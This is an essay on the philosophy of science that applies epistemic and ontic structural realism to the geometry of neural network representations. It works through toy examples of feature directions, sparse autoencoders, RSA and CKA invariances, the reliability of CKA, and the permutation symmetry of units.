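# Epistemic and Ontic Structural Realism about the Geometry of Neural Network Representations

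## What do the two views claim, and how do they apply to a neural network?

Structural realism is a position in the philosophy of science about how much of a successful theory to believe. Physicists have more than once built accurate theories around things that later physicists dropped, such as the ether. Structural realists therefore believe in the relations a theory describes without committing to its account of the things related. The position has two forms. Epistemic structural realists hold that we can know the relations among unobservable things but not the natures of those things. Ontic structural realists hold that relations are all there is, or at least that they are fundamental. John Worrall introduced the position to current philosophy of science in 1989, with an argument based on the shift from Fresnel's optics to Maxwell's, but the idea is older. Henri Poincaré wrote that "the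 true relations between these real objects are the only reality we can attain", a line quoted in the machine-learning paper *Against All Likelihood* (2026).

Researchers face a similar choice when they describe the inside of an artificial neural network. They can use a catalogue of features, each standing for one property of the input, or a geometry, which is the pattern of distances among the internal states that different inputs produce. If the geometry is all that anyone can know about a representation, or all there is to it, then the catalogue cannot simply be a list of things in the network, as it appears to be.

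### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer produces for one input is the activation for that input. It is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit of the layer, a unit being one position in the list. Layers in real language models have thousands of units. Two are enough for an example. Take an invented layer that produces these activations for the names of four cities:

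| Input | Activation | Amount along (0.6, 0.8), "capital city" | Amount along (0.8, −0.6), "in France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Rome | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Lyon | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |
| Turin | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are dot products, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result for Paris is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. Both capitals score 5 on that direction, and the other two cities score 0. Single units are harder to interpret. The second unit is 1 for Paris and 4 for Rome, although both are capitals, because it mixes the two properties. A feature direction is a fixed direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, as (0.6, 0.8) stands for being a capital here. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons, attention heads (the parts of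 a language model that move information between words) and other obvious components often fail to match any functionally meaningful role. This mismatch led researchers to look for directions.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form, that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak form, that they represent some of them that way. The weak form has good support. Simple classifiers, called probes, have repeatedly recovered single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or a model's refusal of a request, and pushing activations along those vectors reliably changes the matching behaviour, according to the review in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). There is also some reason to expect this, since much of what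 a network does to its activations is adding, scaling and shifting, which can handle directions with little distortion. The same review finds the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but its version of the claim also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled. The survey lists counterexamples even to the simpler claim that all features are linear directions, such as the days of the week, which language models represent on a circle. It adds that evidence for one linear feature does not justify the same claim about another.

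Researchers test different claims under the name "linear representation hypothesis", which causes some of the confusion. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. Which representations count as the same is close to a structuralist's question, because the answer determines what belongs to the structure and what is only notation.

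Networks also seem to hold more features than a layer has units, which researchers call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that this is at least possible in principle. It derives that the number of features a network can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the network must both represent and read out its features linearly. Researchers usually separate these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces the reasoning to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components when only a few components are active at once. For the four cities, an SAE with two dictionary entries could rebuild Paris as 5 × (0.6, 0.8)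 + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (7, 1). Each entry, together with its activity, is a dictionary feature.

An SAE with three entries could instead give Paris, Rome and Lyon a direction each, rebuild every activation perfectly, and never need more than one active entry at a time. Two of those directions would be the old ones, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), but the first would now be active only for Rome and the second only for Lyon, so no entry would stand for "capital" or "in France". What an SAE finds therefore depends partly on what its makers ask for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues more generally that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are sparse and linear. The interpretability company Goodfire recalls that researchers initially hoped each direction would represent one concept, with the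 size of the activity showing something like its intensity, but says that straight lines are no longer seen as universal building blocks.

### What epistemic structural realists hold

Most philosophers in this debate use a minimal notion of structure. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) defines a structure as a set of objects and the relations on them, where the objects have no features of their own and a relation is only a list of which objects stand in it. Three people of different heights and three books at different prices have the same structure, because "taller than" and "more expensive than" order their three items in the same way. Epistemic structural realism claims that structure is all we can know about the unobservable world.

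Some versions are more severe than others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) distinguishes three grades. Worrall, Russell and the others were writing about physics and perception. Applying their theses to activations is a further step, which the toy layer makes easier to follow.

On the mildest version, we can learn the properties and relations of things through science, and only the individuals that have them are unknowable. We could then learn everything about how a network's "capital" direction behaves, including any properties it has apart from its relations to other things, but not which individual it is.

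On a stricter version, we also cannot know a thing's intrinsic properties, i.e. those it has regardless of how it relates to anything else. We can know only its relational properties. For example, we could know that the activation for Paris lies at distance 5 from those for Rome and Lyon and at about 7.07 from the one for Turin, but not what it is in itself. This version fits best with how researchers study representational geometry, the pattern of distances or similarities among a layer's activations for a set of inputs.

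Russell in 1927 and Carnap in 1928 went furthest, holding that we cannot know even the first-order relations, only the formal pattern they form. In the case of the four cities, we would know that some symmetric relation links them in a ring, from Paris to Rome to Turin to Lyon and back to Paris, and that it does not link Paris with Turin or Rome with Lyon. We could not know that the relation is one of distance.

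Epistemic structural realism limits our knowledge more than the popular slogan "we know relations but not things" suggests. Frigg and Votsis point out that full realists and epistemic structural realists disagree even about what we can know of relations. A realist who says that mercury is denser than iron claims to know what being denser is. The structural realist claims to know only formal properties of that relation, such as its transitivity. By the same reasoning, a strict epistemic structural realist about neural networks can say that two activations stand in a relation with a certain form, but is not justified in adding that the relation is similarity of meaning.

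The epistemic view is harder to state for networks than for electrons because nothing in a network is hidden in the ordinary sense. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, researchers know every weight, can compute every activation exactly and can change any number at will. If the unobservable part were the numbers, the view would be false, since anyone can read off that Paris is (7, 1). Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead treat features as the unobserved entities, which researchers must posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

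So the epistemic view has to be about features, or more broadly about activations considered as representations. Its defender grants that we can inspect the numbers, but holds that this only ever reveals relations, never what a feature is apart from those relations. This position is coherent, but unlike a structural realist about physics, who has no list of an electron's inner coordinates, its defender must explain why reading a feature's coordinates does not amount to knowing its nature. Presumably the defender would do this by showing that the coordinates could change while everything that matters about the representation stayed the same.

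### What ontic structural realists hold

Worrall's paper left it unclear whether he wanted to limit our knowledge or to revise our picture of what exists. James Ladyman separated the two readings in 1998 and argued for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the two views in statements it admits are crude. On the epistemic view, we can know only how things are related, not the things themselves. On the ontic view, there are no "things", and structure is all there is. Ladyman proposed, in a passage that Frigg and Votsis reproduce, "taking structure to be primitive and ontologically subsistent", so that structure does not depend for its existence on objects that carry it. The two camps can agree completely about what we know but disagree about why we know no more. Epistemic structural realists think something remains hidden, while ontic structural realists think there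 is nothing further to know, or at least nothing basic.

Philosophers have defended quite different claims under the name of ontic structural realism, partly with quantum particles in mind. In *How not to be a Realist*, Votsis (2012) sees their common feature as the rejection of at least one traditional claim about objects. The Stanford entry lists seven theses, several of which overlap, and three of them have a clear application to networks.

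The boldest thesis, eliminative ontic structural realism, is that there are no individuals, only relational structure. Steven French has recently defended it against the standard objection that relations need something to relate. Applied to the toy layer, it means that there is no "capital" direction, and no activation for Paris as a thing in its own right. There is a square arrangement, and "Paris" is a name for one of its corners. Asking how many features the layer contains would assume individual things that, on this view, don't exist.

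Michael Esfeld's moderate ontic structural realism holds that relations require relata, the objects that stand in them, but that these objects need not have any intrinsic properties over and above their relations. Neither objects nor relations are more fundamental than the other. On this view, the "capital" direction exists and researchers can count it as a feature, but they cannot describe it in isolation, because every truth about it is a truth about relations. These include its right angle to the "in France" direction, the cities on which it is active, and the change in later layers if somebody removes it.

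The remaining thesis is that individual objects are constructs. French and Ladyman maintain that individuals have only a heuristic role, and *Remodelling structural realism* (French and Ladyman 2003) sets out to reconceive objects in structural terms. Ladyman and Don Ross later described objects as practical devices that agents use to orient themselves and to build approximate representations of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an eliminativist needs some such account, because science clearly gains something by referring to objects and generalising over them. In a neural network, a feature would then be a device that researchers use to find their way around activation space. The two-entry and three-entry dictionaries for the four cities would describe the same arrangement, and one could ask which is more useful for a given purpose but not which lists the real features.

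### Relations among what?

When the subject is a network, "the relations" can mean at least three things, and writers do not always make clear which they intend.

Most measurements concern relations among inputs. If each row of a table X is the activation for one input, the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ holds the dot products between the activations of every pair of inputs. In the four-city example, the entry for Paris and Rome is 25, and the entry for Rome and Lyon is 0. Two common methods compare networks through such tables. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems' tables of pairwise dissimilarities, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well two centred Gram matrices agree. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares openly available language models by their dissimilarity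 tables and reports strong global alignment and weaker local alignment. Its results suggest that whether models converge depends on the choice of measure and inputs.

The relations may instead hold among feature directions, such as the angle between "capital" and "in France". Even in two dimensions, these differ from relations among inputs. The four activations form a square, which we can describe by its sides, giving the two directions in the table, or by its diagonals, (7, 1) and (1, −7). The first diagonal runs from the city with neither property to the city with both, and the second runs from the capital outside France to the French city that is not a capital. The Gram matrix is the same under either description, so knowing every relation among these inputs does not settle which directions, if any, are the features.

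The relations could also be causal and counterfactual ones among states of the network: which activation at one layer leads to which activation at the next, and what the output would have been if the activation had been different. A table of distances does not contain these relations, but ontic structural realists in Ladyman's tradition would probably regard them as the ones that matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modal structure, meaning what could, would or must happen, is central to the view as French, Ladyman and Ross develop it. By that standard, similarity geometry is at best part of a network's structure, and an ontic structural realist about networks could consider RSA and CKA largely irrelevant.

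An argument for one reading does not necessarily support another. If every large model shared the same table of distances among inputs, that would be a striking fact about the geometry of inputs, but it would not settle whether any model contains individual features.

### Two rivals and a false friend

The two structural views fall between plain realism about features and instrumentalism. A plain realist holds that the "capital" direction is a thing in the network with a nature of its own, which an SAE may find or miss, and that a long enough list of such things would describe what the network represents. An instrumentalist values talk of features for the predictions and interventions it makes possible, and draws no further conclusions from its usefulness. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes instrumentalism about neural representations as the view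 that they are useful fictions. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism is a related but more cautious view, on which one takes claims about unobservable things literally but remains agnostic about whether they are true. Both kinds of structural realist disagree with the plain realist about the natures of individual features, and with the instrumentalist about the structure, which they believe is real. The structural realists closest to instrumentalism hold that objects are constructs. They treat features as devices, much as an instrumentalist does, but believe that the pattern these devices help to describe is real.

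The word "ontic" also has a separate meaning in this field, unrelated to structural realism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to recover the algorithms inside networks, as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. They take "ontic" from the literature on mechanisms, particularly Wesley Salmon. An ontic explanation in that sense consists of real, physical entities, whereas an epistemic explanation makes a phenomenon understandable or predictable and may use idealisations to do so. The contrast is between kinds of explanation and involves no claim that relations are basic. Someone who gives an ontic explanation in which individual features are the real entities believes in exactly what an eliminative ontic structural realist denies.

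### How little joint work exists

Few writers have brought structural realism and neural networks together. The most direct attempt to find structural realism in neural network research is Culcu's *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025). Culcu searched four databases for well-cited papers from 2005 to 2025 that make explicit or implicit philosophical claims about learned representations. An initial screening yielded 27 papers, a review of abstracts and citations cut them to 10, and Culcu analysed 5 in detail. Culcu used a decision tree to classify papers by whether they treat neurons and features as existing independently or as mere nodes, whether they present structure as discovered or imposed by researchers, and, if discovered, whether it is an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealist, meaning that they treat structures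 as human constructs, one as eliminative structuralist, one as non-eliminative structuralist, and none as structural realist.

That zero is weak evidence. Culcu concedes that five papers are too few for statistical inference, that one person did all the coding with no check on agreement between coders, and that the choice of papers depended partly on which ones that person found technically accessible. The five include Zachary Lipton's essay on what people mean by interpretability, a survey of interpretability methods and a review of explainable reinforcement learning. None is a study of representational geometry or SAEs, where one would expect to find structuralist commitments.

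The definitions are a bigger problem than the sample. Culcu defines structural realism as the view that structures exist independently in nature, that science discovers them and that physical systems instantiate them, and does not divide it into epistemic and ontic forms. Culcu separately classifies the view that only structures exist, and that entities are merely nodes, as eliminative structuralism, although this is very nearly what is usually called eliminative ontic structural realism. Non-eliminative structuralism, on which entities exist but are defined by their position, likewise resembles Esfeld's moderate view, but Culcu adds a thesis from the philosophy of mathematics, that structures are abstract mathematical objects. Under the standard definitions, one or perhaps two of the five papers might have counted as structural realist after all.

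In an earlier project, *Cognitive Structural Realism*, Davoody Beni (2019) used neural networks to develop a structural realist account of how scientific theories represent the world. He replaced the set-theoretic structures that structural realists usually work with by connectionist networks and their patterns of activation. In the introduction, he explains that he is drawing on cognitive science and neuroscience to understand a problem in general philosophy of science, rather than addressing specific problems in cognitive science. He was a forerunner in treating activation patterns as a kind of structure that a structural realist could use, but he did not offer a theory of what the activations of a trained network are.

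Work from 2026 comes closer but still falls short. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words and other inputs, share an invariant structure across languages and other modalities. It separates this from the further claims that the shared structure is growing, is accurate, and represents the fundamental structure of reality. One can accept all four claims and still think that each embedding has a nature beyond the structure it shares. *Against All Likelihood* invokes structural realism by name, citing Poincaré and Moritz Schlick as authorities, but its conclusion is about training: models should learn invariant relations instead of memorising examples.

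## What do similarity measures keep, and what do they throw away?

Choosing a measure of similarity between two networks means deciding which changes to the coordinates matter. Every measure has an invariance group, the set of transformations of the activations that leave its score unchanged, and anyone who uses the measure treats those transformations as mere changes of notation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) mentions a survey that lists more than thirty measures. RSA and linear CKA are among the most popular.

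### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience, where Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out the method in 2008. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application that compared people with monkeys. Experimenters showed both species images of animate and inanimate objects and measured activity in the inferior temporal cortex, using brain scans for the people and single-neuron recordings for the monkeys. The scans measured small blocks of tissue, called voxels, which couldn't be matched one-to-one with a monkey's neurons. RSA doesn't need such a match because it never compares individual units.

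Kieval (2022) describes the procedure in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*. Researchers present a set of inputs to one system and record the activation for each. For every pair of inputs, they compute how dissimilar the two activations are and enter the result in a square table with zeros on the diagonal. They do the same for a second system and measure how well the two tables agree, for example by correlating them. The systems can have different numbers of units as long as both receive the same inputs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2014) explain that the table captures which distinctions among the inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

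An invented layer with two units and three inputs shows what this leaves out. The table also gives two altered versions of the layer:

| Input | Original | Rotated | Second unit tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (1, 3) |
| Car | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, −3) |

In the original layer, cat and dog are about 1.41 apart, dog and car 4.47, and cat and car 5.10, so the two animals are much closer to each other than to the car. The rotated layer has the same distances, so RSA with straight-line distance cannot distinguish the two layers.

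Many researchers instead use correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two activations across the units. Kieval explains that this amounts to subtracting each activation's own average and then comparing angles. A rotation can change the result. Subtracting the average turns the original dog into (0, 0), so its correlation with the cat is undefined, whereas the rotated dog correlates perfectly with the rotated cat. Correlation distance in effect treats the direction along which all units rise together as special. RSA's invariance group therefore depends on the choice of dissimilarity. Kieval reports that researchers like correlation distance because it ignores overall magnitude, but leaves open whether this is a principled reason to use it.

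The choice of units matters too. In the human data from Kriegeskorte's team, the separation between faces and bodies faded as the researchers included more voxels, and had almost vanished at 10,000. Researchers can avoid this problem in an artificial network by including every unit, but they still have to choose the layer and the inputs.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks, adapting an existing statistic. They first centre the activations by subtracting from each unit its average over the inputs. In the example, both units already average zero. They then form the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. For the original layer this is:

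| K | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Car | −6 | −4 | 10 |

A second network with activations Y has its own table, L = YYᵀ. To compare the two, one multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and divides by the sizes of the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as one long list of numbers. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Comparing the networks' similarities among inputs therefore gives the same result as comparing their units in all possible pairs.

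The distances used in RSA follow from the Gram matrix, because the squared distance between two activations x and y is x·x + y·y − 2(x·y). For cat and car, this gives 4 + 10 + 12 = 26, so the distance is √26 ≈ 5.10. The centred Gram matrix can also be recovered from the table of squared distances by subtracting the averages of each entry's row and column, adding the overall average and multiplying by −½. For cat and dog, this gives −½(2 − 28/3 − 22/3 + 32/3) = 2, as in the table. So the centred Gram matrix and the table of straight-line distances contain the same information. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) use a result of this kind in *Centered Kernel Distance* to carry their findings from one method to the other. The scores can still differ, because the methods process the information differently. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA removes only the position of the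 whole cloud of points, while RSA also removes the diagonal of the similarity table and the average of its other entries.

Two sets of activations with the same number of units, X and Y, have the same Gram matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other, so the Gram matrix leaves out only that rotation or reflection. A rotation or reflection is a matrix R with RRᵀ = I, so (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, suppose XXᵀ = YYᵀ = K. A sum of the rows of X with weights a has squared length aᵀKa, and the same weighted sum of the rows of Y has the same squared length. The map that sends each sum of X's rows to the matching sum of Y's rows therefore preserves all lengths, and a linear map that preserves lengths is a rotation or reflection. If one network has fewer units, we can add units that are always zero until the numbers match. Harvey and colleagues rely on a related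 equivalence, that the Procrustes distance, which is the smallest gap that remains after rotating and reflecting one set of activations onto another, equals a certain distance between the two Gram matrices.

CKA also ignores position and overall size. It equals 1 exactly when a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a uniform rescaling together turn one set of activations into the other. The original and rotated layers get a CKA of 1, although every coordinate of every activation has changed. Before the rotation, the dog and the cat differed by 1 on the second unit. After it, they differ by 0.2 in the opposite direction.

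### Why draw the line at rotations?

The invariance group should arguably be larger. A typical layer begins by multiplying the incoming activations X by a weight matrix W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the output stays the same. For example, A could triple one unit's activations. Judged by what the network computes, stretching and shearing also look like changes of notation, and some earlier measures treated them that way.

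Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps. First, they prove that such a measure cannot distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activations are linearly independent. The toy layer comes close to this case. A linear map and a shift can turn any three points that are not on a line into any other three such points, so a measure that ignored both would treat all such arrangements of cat, dog and car as the same. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation.

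The tripled layer shows a drawback of this choice. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the units, so every linear readout of the original layer can be recovered after tripling by dividing the second weight by three. Yet CKA between the original and the tripled layer is 392/√(232 × 808), or about 0.91. RSA can react more strongly. Before tripling, the car is nearer to the dog than to the cat, and afterwards it is nearer to the cat. Comparing the two distance tables by rank correlation therefore gives 0.5, although this is a coarse figure with only three pairs.

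*POUR* (2025), which uses CKA to check whether a network has unlearned something, shows that mild unequal stretching barely affects the score. Stretching the toy layer's second unit by a tenth gives a CKA of 0.9998. But copying a unit has the same effect as stretching it, so nine identical copies of the second unit would produce the same Gram matrix as tripling its activations. *Contravariance Theory* makes the general point that scaling and duplication change how much each dimension contributes to CKA. A property that many units carry contributes more to the score, even if the network as a whole contains no more information about it.

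Kornblith and colleagues tested their choice by training ten image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older family of methods. This is good evidence that the geometry left after discarding rotations is reproducible, as a structural realist would hope. It is weaker evidence for CKA over its rivals, since all the measures did reasonably well on transformers. The test also requires only that the matching layer be the most similar one, not that the two geometries be close in absolute terms.

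### Directions survive, but their privilege may not

It is tempting to conclude from all this that similarity geometry contains no directions, only distances. That would be a mistake.

Suppose someone builds a direction v from the activations themselves by adding them up with weights a₁, a₂ and so on. In symbols, v = Xᵀa. To see how much of this direction each input has, take the dot product of every activation with v, which gives the list Xv. Substituting the definition of v gives

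Xv = X(Xᵀa) = (XXᵀ)a = Ka.

With the Gram matrix and the coefficients a, you can compute the direction's value on every input without knowing the coordinates of any activation.

For example, let v = cat − dog, so that a = (1, −1, 0). In the original layer, v is (1, −1), and its values on cat, dog and car are 2, 0 and −2. Subtracting the second column of the Gram matrix from the first gives the same values. In the rotated layer, v becomes (1.4, 0.2), but its values are still 2, 0 and −2.

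Restricting the result to directions built from the data loses little, because any direction splits into a part built from the activations and a part at right angles to all of them, and the second part has the value zero on every input. The Gram matrix also fixes the lengths of directions built from the data and the angles between them, since v·u = aᵀKb for v = Xᵀa and u = Xᵀb. This includes the angle between two feature directions that a researcher defines as, for example, differences between the average activations of groups of inputs.

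The rotation preserves single units in the same sense. The first unit of the original layer has the values 2, 1 and −3. No unit in the rotated layer has these values, but projecting onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives them. The rotation removes only the information that this direction was originally a unit.

Some directions stand out even without that information. The principal components are computed from the data, so the Gram matrix determines how every input scores on them. If a direction were special because the activations vary most along it, we could identify it from the geometry. The four cities have no such direction, because their activations vary equally in every direction. Something in the network would have to single out the square's sides rather than its diagonals, such as a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately.

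The argument extends to SAEs. Rotating the activations and the dictionary together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the activity of the dictionary features, and the usual training objective depends only on these. The best dictionaries for the rotated layer are therefore the rotated versions of the best dictionaries for the original, with the same activity on every input. Real training may depart from this slightly, because common optimisers treat each coordinate separately. An SAE of this kind cannot reveal anything about the activations that their Gram matrix leaves out. The geometry and the assumption of sparsity together determine which dictionaries are best.

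Neither Harvey nor Kornblith applies this result to structural realism, but it affects what structural realists can say. An epistemic structural realist cannot argue that because we know only the geometry, we know nothing about feature directions, since knowing the geometry includes knowing every direction relative to the data. We may still not know which of these directions, if any, have a special role in the network. A plain realist about features needs evidence beyond a successful readout, because the geometry supplies readouts for countless directions that nobody would call features. The result holds only for the inputs in the table. To find the value of cat − dog on a bus, one needs the dot products of the bus with the cat and the dog.

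### What CKA implies about readouts

Harvey and colleagues arrive at the same algebra by asking what the similarity of two representations implies about the information one can decode from them. Suppose a linear readout should produce a target value for each input, and let z list those targets. They choose the weights that maximize the readout's agreement with z minus a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the readout is proportional to Kz. This is Xv = Ka with z in place of a.

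They then give two networks the same target and measure how well the two readouts agree by taking their dot product. Averaged over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this agreement is proportional to the sum of the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalising by the same average for each network with itself gives exactly linear CKA. A CKA of 0.91 therefore means that the two networks' best penalised readouts have an average normalised agreement of 0.91 over these random targets.

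This explains why tripling a unit lowers CKA although it destroys no information. Take the target (1, −1, 0), which is 1 for the cat, −1 for the dog and 0 for the car. The original layer's readout is proportional to 2, 0 and −2. The tripled layer's is proportional to 2, −8 and 6, so the car now scores higher than the cat. The old readout is still available, but the penalty on weights no longer favours it. CKA measures which readouts need only small weights. When Harvey and colleagues penalise the variance of the readout instead of the size of the weights, they get a form of CCA, which is unaffected by stretching.

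These measures are less closely tied to the network's own behaviour. Harvey and colleagues treat ease of linear decoding as a proxy, "even, perhaps, an imperfect proxy", for what a neural system does. They also cite earlier work in which recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry. An average over all decoding targets also includes many that no later layer computes, so two networks could match on every readout they use and still get a modest score.

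### Moving CKA without changing what a network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show how far the score and the behaviour can come apart. They take a set of activations, copy it, and move some of the points in the copy a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖²/s) × √D,

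where ρ is the share of points that stay put, m is the average of those points, s is the average squared length of all the original activations, and D is a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The direction of the move makes no difference. In the toy layer, moving only the dog sends CKA towards about 0.20. In a large dataset, moving one point far enough can send it almost to zero.

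Such a move may not affect a later layer, because the layer's weights can be at right angles to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues tested a related case on an image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images, fitted a linear classifier that was right about 91% of the time, and moved all the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to about 0, but the classifier still labeled more than 90% of both sets correctly.

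They also retrained the network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the table of CKA scores between all pairs of its layers. They made all the layers look alike, or all look different, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a goblin. In the network whose layers they had made look alike, training had moved a group of points from a single class away from the rest, much as in their theorem, although they had not explicitly trained for this.

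High similarity scores can also mislead. The early layers of a network trained on correct labels had high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, although the networks' filters looked very different and were not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues say they do not want to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of these transformations may rarely occur in practice. In the experiment with the moved class, CKA reflected a real change in the distances between classes. But the experiment undermines the inference from geometry to function. For anyone who thinks a network's structure consists of its causal relations, similarity geometry includes differences that don't affect what the network does.

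### How reliable are the scores?

Recent work has found that CKA tends to be too high when computed from a finite set of inputs. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the right invariance group.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected score for two unrelated networks is above zero and grows with the number of units divided by the number of inputs. In the simplest case, where activations spread equally in all directions, two unrelated layers with 1,000 units each would score about 0.09 on 10,000 inputs and about 0.5 on 1,000. Real activations occupy fewer dimensions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still raises scores more for wide networks. Depth also raises scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

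Xiong and colleagues trace part of CKA's bias to each input's dot product with itself. The usual formula includes these products, which are large whether or not the networks have anything in common. They also prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so corrections such as the one in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) can reduce the bias but not remove it.

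Noise can make an uncorrected similarity score misleading by raising or lowering it. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation, or shuffling which input goes with which, raised ordinary CKA but not a debiased version. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a seemingly opposite result, that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. The two results are compatible. When noise dominates one representation, its Gram matrix becomes nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA approaches a value that depends only on the number of inputs and the effective dimension of the other representation. Noise therefore lowers scores that start above that value and raises scores that start below it.

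*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models stabilised with about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises small distances needed about 30,000. Xiong and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the two centred Gram matrices instead of the angle between them. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, and the number of inputs needed for a good estimate does not grow with the dimension of the input space. They claim only that this distance is easier to estimate, not that it is a better notion of similarity.

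These corrections affect the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of different networks converge on a shared model of reality as the networks grow. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one network's inputs, recorded the resulting chance scores, and counted only similarity above that level. When a study reported the best match among layers, they also took the best match in each shuffled comparison. After this correction, the convergence between vision and language models largely disappeared on global measures such as CKA. The models' representations still shared nearest neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours no longer matched.

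This seems to conflict with *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, which found stronger global than local alignment. But that paper compared language models with one another, and they may well share more global geometry with each other than with vision models. If Gröger and colleagues are right about language and vision models, the two mainly share which inputs are represented near each other, which is much less than a Gram matrix contains.

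## Do interchangeable neurons show that units are not individuals?

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Electrons are interchangeable too, and some philosophers concluded from this that electrons are not individuals. That conclusion was one of the original motives for ontic structural realism, which raises the question of whether the same argument works for units.

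### Two particles in two states

Suppose that two particles of the same kind can each be on the left or on the right. French and Rickles, in *Understanding Permutation Symmetry*, use this case to compare classical and quantum physics. If all the arrangements in a row of the table are equally likely, the counts are as follows:

| Particles | Possible arrangements | Count | Chance of one on each side |
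|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, a and b | Both left; both right; a left and b right; b left and a right | 4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons, such as photons | Both left; both right; one on each side | 3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions, such as electrons | One on each side | 1 | 1 |

In the classical count, swapping a and b produces a new arrangement, even though the two particles have the same mass, charge and other intrinsic properties. Each particle therefore seems to have an identity beyond its properties. In the quantum counts the swap produces nothing new, which suggests that the particles have no such identity. Born and Heisenberg drew this conclusion early on, and Hermann Weyl wrote that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron".

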